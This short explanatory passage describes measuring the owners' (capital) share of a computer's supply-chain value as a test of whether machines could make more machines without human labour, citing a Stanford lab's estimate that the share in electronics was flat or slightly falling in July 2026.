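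The most direct test of the whole-economy loop is how much human labour it takes to make more machines. When someone buys a $1,000 computer, part of the money pays workers in the shop, the assembly plant, the chip factory and the mines. The rest goes to the owners of machines, buildings and other capital. The Stanford lab estimates the owners' share across the whole supply chain. If it reached 100%, machines would make machines without paid human labour, and their number could grow as fast as energy and materials allowed. For electronics, this share was flat or slightly falling in July 2026, and the highest share in any industry was below its peak earlier in the century.
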